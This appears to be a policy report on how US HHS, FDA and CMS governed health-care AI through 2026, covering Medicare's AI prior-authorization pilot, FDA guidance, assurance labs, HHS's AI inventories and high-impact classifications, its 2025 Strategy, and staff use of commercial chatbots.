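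Federal officials argue that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs. Doctors and patients told Tahir (2026) that the trial was "horrendous" and full of red tape (*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). In June 2026, Democrats in Congress wrote to CMS asking for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

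Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) released about 1,000 pages for EFF in September and concluded that WISeR had caused widespread delays and denials, with reports of harm to patients. EFF opposes much of this kind of automation, so its summary is not neutral. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) use the October release to argue for stronger legal limits on automated government decisions.

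CMS's own letters are better evidence. Between January and March 2026, CMS confronted four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and denials it questioned. The agency was evidently checking on its contractors within weeks of the launch, but it did not tell the public what it found.

In Texas, according to Nonalgorithmic, the software approved 62 of every 100 requests, and clinicians who reviewed the other 38 approved 22 more, bringing the total to 84. The software had not necessarily made 22 mistakes, because a cautious company might set it to approve only the clearest cases. But if the software had decided alone, the program would have refused 38 of every 100 requests instead of 16. Even with the review, the patients behind those 22 requests had to wait for a person to reach their files.

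### FDA's guidance on devices and drugs

FDA's AI documents from this period are guidance, so a company may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

In December 2024 FDA finalised guidance on "predetermined change control plans", which Congress had authorised in 2022. Suppose a company sells software that finds lung tumours on X-rays and expects to retrain it on images from more hospitals. In its application, the company describes the planned change, sets out how it will test the new version and assesses the risks. If FDA accepts the plan, the company can release the new version without applying again, provided it passes those tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

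Two drafts followed in January 2025. The one on devices covers a product's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after sale, and includes a sample model card. The other is about AI that produces evidence on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be.
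4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough.

In one of FDA's examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and the company wants to use a model to identify low-risk patients who can go home after a dose while the others stay under observation. A patient wrongly rated as low-risk could have the reaction at home, so FDA would expect strong evidence for the model. FDA would ask for less evidence if staff also had an independent way to identify the patients at risk.

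This draft covers some of what the 2023 order called for in a drug-development strategy. It leaves out the use of AI to discover drugs and the order's questions about FDA's budget, staff and legal powers. In January 2026 FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten shared principles for AI in drug development, which are more general than the draft.

FDA also loosened its policy on decision support software that month. Under the Cures Act, some software for clinicians is not a device if the clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. In its 2022 guidance, FDA read this exemption narrowly and treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the revised guidance, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for such software when only one option makes clinical sense and the other conditions are met. ONC's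 argument that FDA oversees the safety of algorithms was therefore weaker in October 2026 than it would have been a year earlier.

### The AI safety program

An AI tool can pass every test before sale and still fail at a particular hospital. The 2023 order was meant to catch such failures through error reports to Patient Safety Organizations. The 2005 statute governing these organizations generally keeps the reports out of malpractice suits, so that staff can describe a mistake without supplying evidence against themselves or their employer.

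For a sepsis warning that never appeared, the intended path would run roughly as follows:

1. A nurse reports that a patient became seriously ill without any warning from the software.
2. The hospital passes the report to its Patient Safety Organization in confidence.
3. The organization classifies it using common definitions, so that analysts can match it with reports from elsewhere.
4. It removes identifying details and sends the report to a central repository.
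5. Analysts find the pattern, and HHS circulates advice to hospitals and developers.

The first step is the weakest because a missing alert is easy to overlook, and the nurse may report only that treatment started late. The report then doesn't mention the AI, and nobody who handles it later can add that information. This is why the order's requirement for a common way to recognise AI-related errors was so important.

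In January 2025, AHRQ's program could use standard reporting forms and a national database of patient safety reports, but the central repository for AI incidents did not yet exist.

The 2005 statute did not depend on the 2023 order, so hospitals can still report AI-related errors in confidence. But the instruction to pool those reports and learn from them ended with the order. AHRQ is also less able to do this work voluntarily, because HHS announced in March 2025 that it would merge the agency into a new Office of Strategy, and cut much of its staff soon afterwards.

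### Assurance labs and the Coalition for Health AI

While error reports arrive after something has gone wrong, assurance labs would test products beforehand and could repeat the tests later. Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of such labs in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. Tripathi was a co-author, as was Troy Tazbaz, who led FDA's work on digital health.

They point out that most hospitals lack the staff and data to test an AI product properly. A developer can test its own product, but it has an interest in the result and may have data from only a few places. A lab with records from many hospitals could check how the product performs on different groups of patients and publish the result, so that each hospital wouldn't have to repeat the work.

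The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Microsoft and Google, hoped to organise the network. In 2024 it drafted standards for certifying labs. Tripathi and Tazbaz sat on its board as federal representatives.

Critics objected that large companies would end up policing their rivals. The institutions with enough patient data to run a lab are mostly big hospital systems, and some of them develop AI or partner with technology companies. A start-up might have to pay a competitor to judge its product and show that competitor how the product works. House Republicans complained to HHS in 2024 about this conflict of interest and that a private group could take over a regulator's job.

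CHAI answered that labs would have to disclose conflicts of interest and protect developers' intellectual property. A start-up would then know if its examiner was also a competitor, but disclosure would not give it another examiner. The objection would be strongest if FDA or CMS required a lab's approval. If testing is voluntary, a start-up can refuse, though it may lose customers who expect a certificate.

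Tripathi and Tazbaz withdrew from CHAI's board in 2024, which removed the most obvious sign of official favour. HHS never gave CHAI or its labs a formal regulatory role, and under the Trump administration the department became openly hostile to CHAI. Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill told Politico in October 2025 that CHAI did not speak for HHS, and accused it of trying to act as a cartel.

CHAI has since begun reaching hospitals through the Joint Commission, the private body that accredits most American hospitals. The two published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service lists this among several independent industry projects, along with a health AI accreditation program from URAC, another private body. The guidance is voluntary, but hospitals would find it hard to ignore if the commission made it a condition of accreditation.

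## What happened after the order was revoked

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Three days later, in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. They were to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance", or propose to do so. The instruction, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, allowed officials to act only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

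The revocation ended the task force's mandate because Congress had not created the task force and nothing else required HHS to have one. The task force had already finished the one job the order specifically assigned it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became Secretary in February 2025, could have kept a similar group going but did not have to.

Revoking the order did not repeal the rules that HHS divisions had made under statutes. For instance, ONC's disclosure requirements remain in effect until December 2026, 23 months after the revocation.

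HHS does not appear to have formally dissolved the task force or withdrawn the January 2025 Plan. Its main AI documents from later in 2025 do not mention either step, and neither does the Congressional Research Service's December 2025 account. In September 2024, HHS described its internal AI work as taking place "in connection with the HHS AI Taskforce", but the equivalent document from a year later does not mention the task force. Most likely, the task force stopped meeting and nobody saw a need to announce it. Formally withdrawing the Plan would have changed little outside HHS because the Plan was never binding.

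### How HHS governs its own AI

The requirements for the government's own use of AI lasted better, partly because two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, also call for them. On 3 April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) replaced Memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21. HHS issued its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* on 30 September 2025.

| | 2024 compliance plan (M-24-10) | 2025 compliance plan (M-25-21) |
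|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Board | Deputy secretary as chair, acting Chief AI Officer as co-chair | Deputy secretary as head, at least two meetings a year |
| Stricter risk class | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Procedure for waivers | HHS to write it in fiscal 2025 | HHS to write it in fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
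| If a division misses the deadline | It stops using the tool until it complies | It stops using the tool until it complies |

The structure is much the same, but the tone is different. In 2024 HHS wrote about removing barriers to "the responsible use of AI". In 2025 it listed nearly the same barriers, dropped the word "responsible" from the heading, and promised to get rid of "burdensome and unmandated directives".

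The definitions also changed less than the labels. Under both memoranda, a tool belongs in the stricter class if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. The division must then test the tool before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. Where appropriate, it must also offer people affected by a decision a prompt human review and a way to appeal.

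A waiver lets a division use such a tool without one or more of these safeguards. In 2024, HHS promised to write a waiver procedure during fiscal year 2025. On the last day of that fiscal year, it was still promising to write one. HHS does not appear to have announced whether its divisions met the April 2026 deadline, but the department's inventories show that the deadline applied to very few of their tools.

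### What the inventories show

HHS still publishes its use case inventory, which it bases on Executive Order 13960 rather than the 2023 order. The fiscal 2024 inventory had 271 entries. HHS later called them all "active or planned", although it had counted 16 as retired.

On 30 September 2025, HHS forecast in one document that new AI uses would raise its total by about 70%. The same day, it wrote in its new compliance plan that the total might "nearly double". The published count for 2025 was 447, up 65% and the most of any agency, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS* reports growth of 148% at FDA, 87% at CDC, 78% at CMS and 51% at NIH. NIH's uses rose from 82 to 124 while its staff fell by more than 4,000 to about 17,000 (Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing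 reductions* (2026)).

These counts are a poor measure of how much AI the department uses, because a chatbot for thousands of employees and a small trial in one office each count as one entry. More than half of the 2025 uses had not got past the pilot stage, as FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* points out. The descriptions are more informative:

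- CDC was testing OpenAI's Deep Research, which reads large amounts of material and writes a report. An internal study rated 94% of the results as successful and high in quality.
- The Office for Civil Rights was testing ChatGPT to explain legal concepts and find patterns in court rulings, and gave "staffing shortages" as the reason.
- The Administration for Children and Families used two tools from the data company Palantir to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programs.
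- NIH was preparing an AI agent to answer employees' questions about ethics policy.

The civil rights entry is worrying because the office that enforces the nondiscrimination rule on decision tools reports that it is understaffed.

The 2025 inventory also leaves a lot out. It has no identification numbers, so readers cannot reliably track a tool from year to year if HHS renames it. Agencies must assess the privacy risks of systems that collect personal information and publish the assessments, but only one entry shows where to find its assessment. HHS's RealFood.gov website sends people with health questions to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, but the inventory omits this use. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, found no answers about how HHS monitors tools for harm or handles appeals. Even so, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that HHS's inventory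 was among the more detailed agency inventories for 2025.

The biggest question is why HHS classed only two of its AI uses as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs classed 59% of its uses that way, the Justice Department 36% and Homeland Security 23%. HHS had presumed another 13 uses to be high-impact, then decided they were not. None of the four uses it put in the stricter classes in 2024 is listed as high-impact in 2025.

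One of the four tools sorted reports about the safety of migrant children whom HHS had released from its care. According to the 2024 entry, the AI would recommend which reports staff should deal with first. The 2025 inventory has a very similar tool, but HHS describes it only as extracting information and checking that forms are complete. If the tool no longer ranks the reports, the lower rating is defensible. If it does, and staff follow its order, the ranking affects how long a child in danger waits for help. HHS's explanation is too short to show whether the tool still ranks reports, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

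Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, suspects an "opportunistic reading" of the definition to avoid safeguards. In HHS's defence, much of its list is office software, and NASA reported only one high-impact use out of 425. But the comparison with NASA is limited because HHS runs Medicare and looks after children. HHS also planned to have generative AI do "the first cut at scoring" essays by applicants for health care scholarships. An applicant with a low first score could reasonably want to know whether a person will read the essay. HHS had put that tool in a stricter class in 2024, but in 2025 did not even list it as presumed high-impact.

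### The December 2025 Strategy

HHS released its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (the December 2025 Strategy) on 4 December 2025. It has five "pillars":

1. **Governance and risk management.** HHS would set minimum safeguards for high-impact AI and keep the inventory up to date.
2. **Infrastructure.** Divisions would share data, computing power and models, so that each team did not have to build its own.
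3. **Workforce.** Employees would get approved AI assistants, training suited to their jobs, and help desks.
4. **Research.** HHS would fund AI research that other scientists can reproduce, and promote open models and data where this is lawful and safe.
5. **Care and public health.** HHS would choose priority conditions, such as heart disease and diabetes, and promote AI tools for them.

HHS (2025) described the Strategy as a "first step" that dealt mainly with internal operations, so it only partly replaces the January 2025 Plan.

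| | January 2025 Plan | December 2025 Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole health and human services sector | Mainly HHS itself, with shorter passages on research and care |
| Equity | Fairness and wider access among the main aims | No goal on equity; civil rights protections in contracts |
| Outside regulation | Possible new rules and audits for hospitals and insurers | A general aim to improve and streamline regulation |
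| Staff tools | Mostly projects in particular divisions | AI assistants for staff throughout the department |
| Measures of success | Priorities without dates | Sample measures without targets |

HHS's silence on equity fits the administration's wider policy. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only "ideologically neutral" language models and called diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology. The risk is that a division checks only a tool's average accuracy and misses that it works badly for one group of patients. HHS could still use contracts to require accuracy checks by patient group, but it set no goal for doing so.

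The Strategy's measures of success are an improvement. HHS suggests tracking the share of high-impact uses with a completed independent review, the time staff save, and deaths from sepsis. Tracking sepsis deaths would test whether AI helps patients. But these deaths can also fall because a hospital hires more nurses, so HHS would need a comparison group to attribute a drop to the software. HHS gives no starting figures or targets for any of these measures.

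### The push for AI in clinical care

On 19 December 2025, HHS issued a request for information on how it should use regulation, reimbursement and research funding to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. It received and reviewed more than 7,000 comments, according to *HHS Vows to Prioritize Guidance, Coordination for AI Adoption in Clinical Care* (Bennet, 2026).

The administration argues that the main obstacle is slow adoption, not a lack of technology. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House attributed the delay in health care to distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards, and recommended a "try-first" culture. Officials added an argument about cost at an online event on 25 June 2026 (HHS transcript, *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI*, 2026). The country spent $5.3 trillion on health care in 2024. Medicare spending was about $1.2 trillion for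 69 million people in 2025, and CMS expects it to reach $2.1 trillion for 78 million people by 2032. Enrolment would grow by 13% and spending by 75%, so most of the increase would come from higher spending per person.

Officials also argued that AI could reach patients who cannot easily see a specialist. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. Deputy National Coordinator Mark Atalla cited a study of people with prediabetes in which an AI-led coaching program did no worse than one led by people.

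That study is good evidence that AI can do one kind of coaching, but much weaker evidence that AI will lower national spending, which also depends on prices and how much extra care people use. HHS had warned in the January 2025 Plan that hospitals and insurers could spend more on administration by buying AI to use against each other.

Critics mostly accept that AI can be useful but object to how quickly it is being adopted. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that AI cannot replace all human decisions, especially during "breakneck downsizing" of the government. Anex-Ries saw no sign in HHS's plans that it had prepared for so much growth. Landi (2026) reports in *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions* that federal officials described their ambitions for AI at an industry event in September 2026 while clinicians debated the risks, and that questions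 about evidence, safety and human oversight were still open.

At the June event HHS reported three needs from the comments, which Olsen (2026) also describes in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*:

- **Coordination.** Companies and hospitals want consistent answers from the divisions, and want to know which one to approach.
- **Support with adoption.** A clinic has to fit a tool into its daily work and decide who is responsible for it, even if regulation and payment are already in order.
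- **Evaluation.** Clinicians and patients want a way to tell whether a tool is good, and for what.

HHS had made proposals on each of these in the January 2025 Plan, 17 months earlier. Hospitals will soon have less information for evaluating AI, because ONC finalised the repeal of its model card requirements four months after the June event.

The event did not cover reimbursement. FDA's Rick Abramson promised clearer rules, oversight proportionate to risk, and attention to how products perform after sale. He gave no specific policies because FDA was still developing them, but said the agency would release ideas for public comment "in very short order".

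The most ambitious project that officials presented was ADVOCATE, a program at ARPA-H. Its manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, wants an AI agent that can do everything a clinician can do over the phone, starting with heart failure. If a patient's connected scale showed a sudden weight gain, which can mean fluid is building up, most current software would tell the patient to call a doctor. The ADVOCATE agent would check the patient's health record, ask about symptoms and, if appropriate, change the dose of a medicine itself.

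ARPA-H is funding three parts of the program separately. One group of teams will build the agent, and another will build a system that helps people supervise it once it is in use. Health systems will help develop the technology and then test it in randomised trials. The trials are the strongest part of the design because they can show whether patients do better. Supervision may be harder, because a doctor who has to approve every dose change will save little time, and one who sees only the cases that software selects may miss mistakes in the rest.

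The new policy also covered human services. The Administration for Community Living was running a prize competition for AI tools to support the roughly 63 million people who care for older or disabled relatives, as well as the home care workforce. The judging criteria included privacy, human accountability and a rule that AI should "supplement, not replace" human connection.

### Commercial models for HHS staff

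HHS moved faster in giving AI tools to its own employees. On 2 June 2025 FDA launched Elsa, a generative AI tool that helps its staff summarise information and review clinical trial protocols. HHS gave all employees access to ChatGPT in September and to Anthropic's Claude in December, after Anthropic offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 a year. By June 2026 HHS was planning a pilot for employees who need more than a chatbot (Kelley, 2026, *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots*).

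This dependence on outside companies soon caused trouble. Elsa had run on Claude, but in 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic across the government after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and FDA began moving Elsa to Google's Gemini. A new model may answer the same question differently, so FDA's reviewers have similar reason to want it tested as FDA has when it expects device makers to test new versions of their software before release.

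Claude remained in use elsewhere in the department. HHS announced on 19 October 2026 that it intended to give Anthropic a temporary contract without competition, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis. It planned to hold a competition for several suppliers later.

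Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, took the notice as an admission that HHS had become dependent on Claude. HHS has a reasonable case for a short extension, since employees would otherwise lose a tool in the middle of their work. Its claim that no other product would do is much weaker, because it had already given the same employees ChatGPT. HHS had also promised in the December 2025 Strategy to avoid this kind of dependence on one supplier.

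The introductory price was due to end on 31 October. Four days earlier, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole government, announced a 40% discount on Claude with no minimum purchase (FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026)). Agencies would now pay based on usage, so wider use by staff would cost HHS more.

In late November, HHS was also testing AI on requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records, according to *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* (Robles, 2026). The department hopes AI will make its responses more efficient.
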